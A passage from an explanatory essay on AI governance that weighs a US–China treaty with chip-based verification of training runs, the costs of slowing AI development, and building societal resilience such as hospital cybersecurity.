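On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A treaty could bind developers that no single government controls. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the leading developers. The two governments have made a small start with an AI incident-reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

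Neither country would hold back for long without a way to check on the other. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how inspectors might do it. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training to confirm that the records matched the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so nobody could assemble a large secret supply.

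Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 5% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from the run (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If the run used only 1% of the chips, the chance would be 63%. If it used only unregistered chips, the chance would be zero, so tracking the chips matters more than inspecting them often.

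Checks like these work best on pretraining, which needs many chips working together for a long time. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers. Better methods also reduce the computing power a model needs. If that requirement halved every year, a run that needs 5% of the chips today would need about 0.6% in three years, and the same 100 checks would catch it less than half the time.

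Inspectors working inside each lab could see what can't be learned from the chips. American companies have begun to accept inspectors from METR, but inspectors from a foreign government would be harder to accept, because China and the United States both regard their best models as strategic assets.

The treaty would also need a penalty. The other side could resume its own development or cut off the violator's supply of chips. Resuming is the more believable threat because it requires nobody else's help, but it would restart the race.

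### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei, who wants to slow down, also gives the most personal account of the harm a slowdown could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown that delayed those cures by one year would lead to a very large number of deaths, and the catastrophe it was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

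Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay leads to five million deaths and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. A supporter would say that a reduction this small is easy to achieve. An opponent could reply that nobody can show that a given law lowers the risk at all, especially if a careless developer uses the year to catch up.

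A binding rule could also weaken defences. Pachocki believes there is a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. That work could continue with current models under a rule that only stopped labs from training stronger ones, but a rule that also stopped labs from using their best current models might prevent it. This is a good argument for limiting training before limiting defensive use.

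### Preparing for the developers nobody can bind

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling developers. They think AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge governments to reform their institutions.

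For a hospital, resilience might mean installing security fixes within hours, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and being able to treat patients while its computers are down. These measures help whether an attack comes from an accident at a careful lab, a developer that signed no commitment, or a criminal with a downloaded model. They don't require anyone to detect a secret training run or persuade China to sign a treaty, and they would be useful even if the fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

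Attackers can change faster than institutions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw AI-assisted attacks rise markedly within about three months, while many organisations had left the same weaknesses open for years. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is checkable, since the attempt either works or doesn't, while getting a hospital to reorganise is highly open-ended. AI may therefore help attackers sooner than it helps their targets.
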